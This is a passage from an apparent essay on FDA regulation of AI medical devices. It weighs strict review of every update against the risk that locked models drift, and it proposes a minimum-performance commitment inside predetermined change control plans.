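The main argument for strict approval is that every change can add a hazard that nobody has reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA also denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices from premarket review and reaffirmed change control plans as its preferred approach, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. The driving-planner updates support this caution, since none of them measurably helped in simulation.

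Critics reply that a locked model can also become unsafe. *AEGIS* argues that current frameworks provide no systematic response to drift in a model's performance. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay getting improvements to patients. The rebuilt sepsis models support the critics' view, because they did worse on later records even though nobody had changed them.

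Change control plans only partly address both concerns. They let a manufacturer release a tested update sooner, but don't require it to release one. The FDA does not treat an unused plan as a violation, so a company can hold an authorised plan for yearly retraining and leave the original model in service as its performance declines. In its guidance, the FDA does ask how the manufacturer will respond to unexpected performance problems, and the manufacturer could include a minimum standard in its plan. For the wristband, it could commit to measuring sensitivity every year on a random sample of current wearers, and to repairing, updating or withdrawing the detector if sensitivity falls below 90%.
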